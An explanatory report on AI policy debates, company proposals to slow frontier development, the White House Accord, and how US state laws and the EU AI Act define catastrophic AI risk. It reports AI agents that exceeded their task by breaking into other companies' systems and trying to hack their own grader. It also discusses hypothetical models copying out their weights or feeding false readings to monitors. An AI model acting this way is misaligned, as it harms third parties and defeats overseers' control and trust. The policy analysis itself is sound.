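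A group may also ask for less than it wants. ControlAI's British campaign statement calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, but its founder, Andrea Miotti, says in California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI* that countries should prohibit superintelligence. A member of parliament who is unsure about extinction can sign the statement and refuse to back a ban, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of support for one.

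The simplest reason to work on transparency is probably that it is legally feasible. An American state can require companies to publish safety plans, but it can't bind China. Even a national ban faces serious obstacles. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban superintelligence. It would also pause development of systems that take at least 10^25 operations to train until a new federal department had staff and safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison.

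Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats then won both chambers in November, and Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* reports that one of the bill's supporters called for a ban the next day. But any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January has to be reintroduced, and Donald Trump, who has resisted stricter oversight, could veto it. Overriding a veto would take two thirds of each chamber. So an activist who wants a ban could reasonably spend the year on a state disclosure law instead.

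Even someone who fears a takeover also has a reason to support transparency. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, whom Encode quotes, says many of the most worrying risks come from how companies use models internally. Requiring approval before release would not restrict that use, and could lengthen the time in which only the company has access to the model. Requiring companies to disclose internal risks would help more, if someone could act on the information. PauseAI would require approval before training.

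Even mild demands attract strong opposition. Leading the Future, an industry-backed political group, spent $8 million against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had worked on the state's AI safety law. Bores narrowly lost his 2026 congressional primary. Rival groups had spent more than $18 million to support him.

### Why groups with different fears make the same demand

The signatories of FLI's letter include the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, the conservative commentator Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Yoshua Bengio, another AI researcher, wants systems that can't harm people through misalignment or misuse. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt objects to AI that imitates people, grooms children and makes money from advertising. The letter is short and sets only two conditions, so all of them could sign it, but it doesn't settle their disagreements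 about what would count as success.

FLI's poll, which it released with the letter, shows a similar division among the American public. Hardin reports that 64% think nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* breaks that figure down: 30% would never allow it, and 34% would allow it once developers had shown it to be safe. The two groups want the same law today and would oppose each other on the day scientists reached a consensus. (Tegmark's claim that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence seems to count everyone except the 5% who favour unregulated development, which is a different question.)

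A single organization can also present both scenarios. *Gradual AI Disempowerment* (Eisenpress, 2024), written for FLI, describes a takeover with no dramatic moment. As in Kulveit and colleagues' account, competition pushes firms to appoint AI managers, and it also rewards political parties that rely on AI. Eisenpress says this doesn't necessarily require an AI beyond human comprehension. Yet he concludes, much as the letter does, that people must prove more powerful AI safe and beneficial before creating it. A ban on superintelligence alone would leave his scenario possible, because systems below that level could still manage firms.

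Sen. Bernie Sanders also combines several fears. His office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* cites AI agents that escaped their developers' control, new viruses designed with AI, and the power of "Big Tech oligarchs". *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* points out that people can support restraint because of problems other than alignment. A voter who cares only about the oligarchs might be satisfied if the government owned the companies, but PauseAI would still object to what the companies were building.

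Advocacy organizations openly support some measures for several reasons. PauseAI wants to forbid training on copyrighted material because this would help with copyright, slow the growth of inequality and delay superintelligence. An illustrator could support the rule only to protect copyright, and someone who read only its text would be unlikely to guess that it was also meant to delay superintelligence. ControlAI built a coalition for a ban on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings. ControlAI's *Fighting to keep humanity in control* describes its partners as "chiefly outside the AI risk sphere". Such a campaign can win allies and introduce the group to legislators, whether or not it affects the development of superintelligence.

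Groups with different concerns can also unite against a proposal. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* collects objections to a proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Encode wanted state legislators to be free to respond to emerging risks, while the Teamsters, a labor union, thought the proposal would harm workers. The groups only had to agree that states should keep the power to act, and could still ask for quite different laws.

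### Research on why people disagree about AI risk

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the sources of disagreement in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, an American show with many guests from the AI field. They used several language models to break each argument into a conclusion and its premises, which could be facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions or value judgments. The models also filled in unstated premises, and two people checked the results for a sample of 30 speakers.

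The interviews yielded 1,943 conclusions, of which 209 concerned existential risk: 87 optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. The researchers paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones by different speakers and found that 7,526 of 9,182 pairs, or 82%, contradicted each other. The share was 37% for employment and 26% for AI's effects on human relationships. Optimists and pessimists on those two topics often made compatible claims.

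People disagreed about existential risk mainly because they made different forecasts and causal claims. The AI scientist Yann LeCun expects countermeasures to keep up with gradual progress, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of a superintelligence is impossible. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from a failure. Values and definitions mattered more in arguments about relationships, such as whether comfort from an artificial companion counts as real connection.

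These results support the idea that people who fear different futures disagree mostly about how the world works, but the evidence has limits. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts or voters, and the unstated premises are partly the language models' interpretation. Each conclusion also appears in many of the 9,182 pairs, so the pairs are far from independent and a few talkative guests could substantially affect the percentages.

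Koçak and colleagues compared opinions about risks, not support for particular laws, so their results can't show that beliefs about scenarios predict policy preferences. FLI's poll comes slightly closer, since most respondents called extinction and loss of control a "very good reason" not to develop superhuman AI. But people can approve of a reason that didn't lead them to their view, and FLI campaigns for a prohibition. A better test would show randomly chosen people different accounts of how AI might cause a catastrophe, then ask all of them to choose between a ban, a disclosure law and protected human jobs.

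## What frontier AI companies ask for and what they expect

Frontier AI companies also want rules from governments, and in 2026 some of their leaders began asking for rules that would slow them down. The companies know more about their models than the advocacy groups do, but they also have far more money at stake, which makes it harder to infer what they believe from what they ask for.

### What each company wants

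Anthropic has made the most detailed requests. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, complains that political institutions move too slowly for AI. In four years, he writes, models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Earlier policy mostly required companies to publish tests and report incidents. According to saanyaojha's *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, Amodei argues that some risks are now specific enough to test for, and therefore to regulate. He wants independent testers to examine the most powerful models before release for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

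OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in July that the world might have to slow AI development so that society could "harden" against new capabilities. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that he said this after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and another company, Modal Labs. Amodei mainly wants time for alignment research, whereas Altman's reason is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience. By Altman's reasoning, a delay would achieve little if hospitals and power companies did nothing with the extra time, though it could still achieve a lot by Amodei's.

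Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, supported Amodei's call for a slower pace, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He has said that safety controls aim to give people confidence that the technology "works in the way that we intend", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Someone who considers AI a normal technology could want the same thing. But Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed a letter asking for the means to slow AI down, so a company's public position may not match what its senior researchers expect.

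### The employees' letter

That letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-ins. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted by the programmer Simon Willison). Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatures from employees of leading AI companies, and the total soon passed 1,300. Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, both signed.

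The signatories want governments to develop the means of slowing AI in case it becomes necessary, but they do not ask for a pause. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they argue that no company or country can slow AI down alone.

The American think tank IFP finds three claims in the letter: AI companies are close to fully automating their research, automation would pose serious risks, and building the option to slow down is a good way to address them. People can support the request without accepting the first claim. Someone who thinks automated research is 20 years away might still want inspection methods to be ready. OpenAI was itself vague about timing in its statement on the letter, which thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* as saying the world would need to slow AI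 "at some point in the future". MIRI could also support the request, because the same tools would help enforce a halt.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further than the letter in September and said companies had to slow down. He proposed three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier AI company gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
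2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

The later steps depend on the evaluators, because a company has little reason to slow down if it can't tell whether its rivals are doing the same. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom banking regulators sometimes place inside banks. The second step also faces a legal obstacle. An agreement between competitors to delay their products can look like a cartel, so Amodei wants limited exemptions from antitrust law for cooperation on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*

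One of his two reasons for slowing down is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it helps to build its own successors. He thinks that if this continues, AI could improve faster than people learn to understand and control it.

Amodei's other reason is the attack on Hugging Face, in which a large group of OpenAI's agents went after targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but Amodei argues that agents with the same faults and greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

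A disaster of that size would be terrible, but people could recover from it. Amodei expects the possible damage to grow as AI becomes more capable, so his threat model includes warnings before a disaster that people couldn't recover from. He treats the Hugging Face attack as one of these warnings. His forecast also assumes that defenders won't improve as fast as the agents. Kapoor and Narayanan would question this, since they expect defenders to benefit from the same tools.

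Extra time is useful only if researchers can learn something with it. Amodei says a pause made little sense in 2023, when models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he thinks an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the danger. MIRI would presumably reply that the hardest problems appear only in systems too capable to study safely.

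### A speed limit on AI research

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a possible law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit to prevent recursive self-improvement with no human involvement, and would control the overall pace of frontier AI.

Amodei's speed limit would be a longer version of Anthropic's own 14-day wait for newly trained models. He wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

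An example with invented numbers shows how such a rule might work. Suppose a company takes 160 days to develop a model, and each new model halves the time needed for the next one. Five models take 160, 80, 40, 20 and 10 days, or 310 days in total. If the company has to wait 14 days before each model can help build its successor, the total rises to 366 days. With a 90-day wait, it rises to 670. The fifth model would follow the fourth after 10 days without a rule, 24 days with the 14-day wait, and 100 days with the 90-day wait.

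The rule therefore delays research most when AI does nearly all of it, which is also when people most need time to examine each new model. But the example probably overstates the effect, because older models could keep working during the wait. Another weakness is that the limit applies to models and not to methods, so if an older model discovered a much better way to train AI, the company could use it immediately.

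### Why Amodei wants a slowdown and not a ban

Amodei opposes stopping AI development because he thinks authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, its benefits would be great, and companies can build it safely. Only the first reason depends on what other countries do. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. The other two reasons suggest he would not.

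Most of the argument depends on the claim that companies can build AI safely. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain why he believes the claim, or how Anthropic would find out that it was wrong. Slowing down is sensible if the danger comes from carelessness and haste, but makes much less sense to someone who believes, like ControlAI, that no amount of care would be enough.

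Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, but he thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If American companies slowed down for a year and Chinese companies did not, the lead would disappear. He therefore wants to restrict China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment and prevent the theft of models. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wants action against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model.

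These restrictions may make his third step, getting China's agreement, harder. Alberto reports that the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance. Donald Trump also rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of six companies. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signers as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

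The one-page text commits each company to four layers of control:

- Technical controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models, particularly in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical threats
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems
- An outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls independently
- An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees repairs

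The companies also promise to make sure their models don't hack into technical systems in unintended ways. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories say only that it may make sense to turn the steps into law later.

The text states some of the dangers. Its design also implies that a company can notice a dangerous fault and correct it in time, since controls and audits of this kind are worthwhile only if it can. That premise fits another incident like the Hugging Face attack, or a user seeking help with a weapon. The signatories do not say when a company must stop training, the provision that someone who feared a sudden takeover would want most. They also promise nothing about how many people AI might replace.

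The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord's opening principle, that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The opening principle is in tension with "Pacing the Frontier", whose signatories think no company can slow development alone. Both Amodei and Zuckerberg could sign the accord because it doesn't mention the pace of development.

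The outside audits are the part most likely to reveal something the companies would rather hide. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. A company could choose a lenient auditor or a narrow set of questions. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells such assessments and might gain from stricter standards, but that doesn't change what the accord leaves out.

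Administration officials met the companies again on December 3, two months after the signing, and set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an auditor by the end of 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same day. At the time of the meeting, it was too early to tell whether the audits would change what any company did.

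### Fear or self-interest

Some critics think the companies ask for regulation because it would protect them from competitors. Economists use the term regulatory capture for cases where an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argues that strict regulation of frontier developers would let companies with many lawyers write the rules and keep everyone else out. He adds that Amodei worries about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would have the power to switch it off.

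Anthropic's requests give this reading some support. A crackdown on distillation may keep dangerous abilities away from careless developers, but it would also stop competitors from cheaply copying Anthropic's models. Amodei also published his September essay while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which invited suspicion. Alberto mentions the view that the essay was marketing for the sale, but he prefers to take Amodei's worries at face value.

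saanyaojha replies that Amodei made similar arguments when OpenAI was clearly ahead, while Anthropic was catching up, and after it took the lead. This counts against the idea that he invented the danger to protect a lead. It is weaker evidence of sincerity than it seems, because a company in second place also gains if regulators slow down the leader.

Sincere beliefs can also serve the interests of the people who hold them. People who think AI is both dangerous and manageable are more likely to found a safety-minded AI company than people who think it harmless or uncontrollable. Once the company is worth a great deal, its leaders have a strong motive to keep believing that someone can build AI safely. That belief deserves more suspicion than their statements about danger, because it lets them stay in business. A ban would end much of that business, while a slowdown that applied equally to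 competitors might cost the company very little.

### What the companies give up

A company's sacrifices are better evidence of what it believes than its statements, provided that a company with no fear of AI would have been unlikely to make the same sacrifices.

| Act | Cost to the company | How self-interest could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the White House Accord | An internal team, an auditor and a board committee | It reassures customers and may prevent stricter rules |
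| Supporting limits on chip sales to China | Little, if the company doesn't sell chips | It slows Chinese competitors |
| Opposing a federal law that would broadly override state AI laws | More laws to follow | Smaller competitors may find those laws harder to follow |
| Asking Congress not to weaken liability | Damages when the company has been careless | Poorly, unless its rivals are more careless |
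| Admitting outside evaluators | Exposure of secrets and mistakes | It may win the trust of investors and customers |
| Delaying the use of new models in research | Time lost to competitors | It may improve the company's security |

Amodei supports three bills on chip controls, and says he publicly fought the 2025 attempt to block state AI laws. He also wants any federal safety law to leave companies liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with the law. These last two positions are probably the hardest of his to explain by self-interest, because they would expose Anthropic to more lawsuits and more regulators. However, Anthropic would face that added exposure only if Congress agreed with him.

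Hosting outside evaluators already places some burden on the companies. Six METR researchers have had access to Anthropic's new models since mid-October, with privileges similar to those of employees, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. OpenAI matched the commitment. thezvi says that neither company has given its evaluators the full access it promised, partly to protect its intellectual property. These limits could mean that a company only wants good publicity, or that it is sincere but fears leaks to its rivals.

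Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest period that Amodei wants Congress to require. A critic can say that Amodei knows what safety requires and doesn't do it. Amodei can answer that a 90-day wait would use up most of a lead that is rarely more than a few months, which is why he wants a law. The short wait is consistent with both explanations. The critic would have much better evidence if Congress made everyone wait 90 days and Anthropic then lobbied for exceptions.

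Google's conduct is just as hard to interpret. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, soon after Hassabis supported a slower pace. He may have changed his mind, lacked the authority to stop the releases, or thought that these models were safe enough. He may also have meant that Google should slow down only when its competitors did.

Political spending is clearer evidence that donors oppose a measure than of why they oppose it. Some donors to Leading the Future's campaign against Alex Bores may have thought an AI catastrophe was very unlikely. Others may have feared one but still preferred a single national law to the state law he had worked on.

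## Which catastrophes frontier AI laws are written to prevent

Three American state laws define an AI catastrophe in almost the same words. California enacted the first, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in September 2025. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Alex Bores worked on, that December. In March 2026 she signed an overhaul that brought it close to California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. All three laws require the largest developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report certain incidents, so the definition of a catastrophic risk determines which dangers a company has to plan for.

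### The definition in California, New York and Illinois

In SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to a large loss. Either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or property damage exceeds $1 billion. The loss must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

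- It gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contain the same definition. The definition counts deaths and serious injuries together, so an incident with 30 people dead and 25 seriously injured is large enough. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage.

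The definition excludes information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in a similar form, harm to which the model did not materially contribute, and lawful activity of the federal government. These laws therefore do not address the fear that officials will use AI to take power over everyone else by lawful means.

A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. The main duties apply only to large developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. An investor-funded start-up with almost no revenue could train such a model. It would have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about the model, such as its languages and intended uses, but it would not need a safety plan. In all three states, the civil penalties for failing to report apply only to large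 developers, so the start-up would not face them.

California's legislature says in the findings of SB 53 that it wants to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It adds that these companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future, and that the state may need another law then. This approach relies on the state having time to pass that law.

The findings also list AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as dangers that worried California's legislators. New York copied much of the passage but left out the list, and Illinois enacted no findings. California's law therefore states that a model might evade its developer's control, while Illinois's law only implies it, since its clause about evading control would be pointless if no model could do so.

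### Critical harm in SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the state's first attempt, used the term "critical harm". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The bill gave no number for "mass casualties". Unlike SB 53, it also had an open category for other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

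Under SB 1047, a series of cyberattacks could together have caused critical harm. If an AI agent attacked 100 water companies and did $20 million of damage to each, the bill would have counted the $2 billion total. SB 53's $1 billion damage threshold applies to a single incident, so the state would have to argue that the whole campaign was one incident.

SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, and to new versions of those models fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. It had no revenue test, so it would have covered the start-up.

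### Systemic risk in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act uses a broader term, "systemic risk", for the dangers of general-purpose models. A systemic risk is specific to the most advanced of these models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread widely. The impact may come from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act sets no minimum number of deaths. It presumes that a model is among the most advanced if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

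A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can comply with the Act. It names four risks every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of large groups or important decision-makers; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and should proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's duties.

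| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Over 10^26 operations, plus a cost of over $100 million | Over 10^26 operations | Presumption above 10^25 operations |
| Revenue test | None | Over $500 million for the main duties | None |
| Smallest harm | Mass casualties or, except for weapons, $500 million in damage | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | A significant impact, with no number |
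| Single incident required | No | Yes | No |
| Link to a model | The model causes or materially enables the harm | The developer's work on the model materially contributes | The risk is specific to the most capable models |
| Loss of control | Through the crimes or comparable harms that result | Named, but only if the harm is large enough | Named in the Code |
| Models used only inside the company | Yes | Yes, mostly through confidential reports | Doubtful if the company never puts the model on the market |
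| Main omissions | Smaller harms, and information that ordinary people can find elsewhere | Many small harms, public information, and lawful federal activity | Harms that less capable models cause equally well |

Under the American definitions, a disaster that kills 51 people and one that kills everyone are the same kind of event. This helped make the laws acceptable to people with different fears, since a legislator could have either disaster in mind. But the two call for different safeguards, and the laws mostly let companies choose them.

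### An AI-assisted biological attack

Suppose a man with little training uses a new frontier model to make a pathogen and releases it at an airport, killing 20 people and seriously injuring 40. The American definitions most directly describe a case close to this one.

In California, New York and Illinois, the 60 victims exceed the threshold. It is harder to decide whether the model gave the man expert-level help or only repeated what he could have read elsewhere. Its developer might show that every step appears in some scientific journal. The state could answer that the model chose the right steps, put them in order and corrected his mistakes, which no journal would have done. SB 1047's exclusion was narrower, because it covered only information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from other sources. But under that bill, a court would have had to decide whether 20 deaths and 40 injuries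 were "mass casualties".

SB 1047 also covered unmodified copies of a model and many modified ones. A developer that published a model's weights could still have faced a lawsuit for failing to take reasonable care if an attacker removed the safeguards. That rule would have mattered most to developers of open models, who can't control what other people do with their copies.

California's SB 53 requires developers to publish how they test for dangerous capabilities and what they do about them. It doesn't forbid them from releasing a model that could help someone make or use a weapon. After an attack, the developer must report the incident within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. If people are still in imminent danger of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

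The EU has a much lower threshold for reporting. A single death would be enough, because the Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted in DLA Piper (2025), includes one that "directly or indirectly" leads to the death of a person. The Act also requires the provider to assess and reduce systemic risks beforehand, and weapons of this kind are on the Code's list.

### A model that escapes without causing damage

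Suppose a model copies its own weights to a server outside the company. Staff discover the copy ten days later and delete it, and nobody is hurt. A person who fears a sudden takeover would consider this one of the most important events a government could hear about, because the next escaped model might be harder to find.

SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident." Two are unauthorized removal of a model's weights and loss of control of a model, but these count only if they result in death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model using deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

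The duty to report thus depends on how the model escaped. If it sent false readings to the monitoring software, the company probably has to tell the state. If it escaped through a connection a careless engineer left open, the company probably doesn't, although the escaped copy would be equally dangerous. Deception also doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it. That exception could be hard to apply to an incident like the July break-in at Hugging Face, which hurt nobody and began during a test of hacking ability.

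SB 1047 handled this case better. It required a report within 72 hours of any escape of a model's weights that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, whether or not the model had deceived anyone. The New York State Senate text of the original RAISE Act also required only "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk for a safety incident, not an actual injury. New York dropped this test when it adopted California's definitions.

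The state might still learn about the escape another way. Large developers in all three states must send officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Their safety plans must also address models that circumvent oversight. California and Illinois protect employees responsible for addressing these risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public. The final RAISE Act has no such protection, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, but it lets the state office in charge consider additional reporting requirements. A quarterly summary could help officials notice a trend, but it would probably arrive too late to help find a missing copy.

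Europe's general definition of a serious incident depends on harm too, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. DLA Piper notes that many of its terms are vague or undefined. The Commission has drafted guidance on them, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* points out that the draft applies only to high-risk systems, which have their own reporting rule. It doesn't cover the separate reporting duty of companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models.

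The Code of Practice fills part of this gap. It gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and it lists a model's removal of its own weights as an example. A company that hasn't signed, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, could argue that the Act itself requires no report when nobody has suffered harm. The rules for general-purpose models also might not apply if a company keeps a model for its own use and never puts it on the European market. California's law is clearer on this point, because its definition of catastrophic risk covers development, storage and use as well as deployment.

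### Ten years of lost human influence over public decisions

In the last case, a state government gradually turns its decisions over to AI, starting with building permits and welfare claims. After five years, AI systems from several companies also draft most bills and recommend most judicial sentences. Every system works as its seller promised, but after ten years the officials who still sign the documents no longer understand the decisions well enough to change them.

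Nothing that happens in this decade counts as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. It involves no single incident, weapon or crime, and no system evades its user's control. The damage is also hard to trace to one developer, because each supplied a small part of what the government uses. Lowering the thresholds from 50 people to five, or from $1 billion to $1 million, would not bring these events under the laws, because the definitions describe a different kind of event.

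SB 1047's category of other grave harms looks more promising, but it covered only harms to public safety and security. A lawyer could perhaps argue that a government nobody can control threatens both. Even then, the bill's duties would have applied only to a few expensive models, and a welfare office can replace its staff with cheap ones.

The EU's definition comes closest, because it includes foreseeable negative effects on fundamental rights and society as a whole, and requires neither a sudden event nor a death. But the risk has to be specific to the most capable models. If ordinary models could do the same office work, a provider could say that its advanced model adds little to the danger. Of the four risks that the Code names, harmful manipulation is the most relevant, yet the officials in this example gave up their influence willingly. Incident reporting wouldn't reveal much either,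 unless one of the systems broke a law that protects people's rights. (The Act also has an article on human oversight, but it applies to high-risk systems, not to general-purpose models as such.)

These omissions don't prove that legislators dismissed gradual disempowerment, since states also regulate automated decisions through other laws, such as the Colorado act against biased decisions. But bias is a fault in particular decisions, and removing it would not ensure that anyone understands how the government works.

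### How shutdown and liability gave way to transparency

SB 1047 would have required much more of developers than any of the three laws that followed it. Under the bill, a developer had to be able to shut down the training of a covered model, and every copy under its control, before training began. If there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or enable a critical harm, the developer could not release it or use it for anything except training and evaluation. The developer also had to take reasonable care to prevent such harms and hire an outside auditor every year.

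SB 1047 would have required operators of very large computing clusters to be able to cut off customers who were training or running models. The rule applied to clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second, which is about 50,000 H100 chips at their 8-bit speed. MIRI's draft treaty starts to apply to clusters of 17 such chips. SB 1047 was suited to a danger from a few enormous projects, and would have missed the small hidden cluster that worries MIRI.

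The bill's findings mention biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and cyberattacks. They don't mention a model acting against its developer's wishes, but the bill implies a premise about such loss of control, because some of its duties are hard to explain otherwise. Switching off a released model would help against criminals who misuse it, but a half-trained model that nobody outside the company can use is mainly dangerous if it can act by itself. The reporting duty also covered models that acted without a user's request.

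Legislators had heard the argument. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a June 2024 hearing, opens with a letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warn that loss of control could end in human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor heard many opponents complain that the government was overstepping its authority. That complaint makes sense if the strictest duties depended on a forecast that the findings did not defend and many reasonable people rejected.

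In his veto message of September 29, 2024, Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous. He thought this could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions, and so would burden even the simplest uses of a large model. This objection is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the danger depends on how a model is used.

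After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. Exactly one year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which turned those recommendations into law.

SB 53 doesn't address Newsom's main objections to SB 1047. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, adds a revenue test that leaves out more developers, and applies regardless of the setting in which people use a model. Instead, it changes what developers have to do. It drops the duty to be able to shut a model down and the ban on unreasonably risky releases, although its findings name loss of control, which SB 1047's did not.

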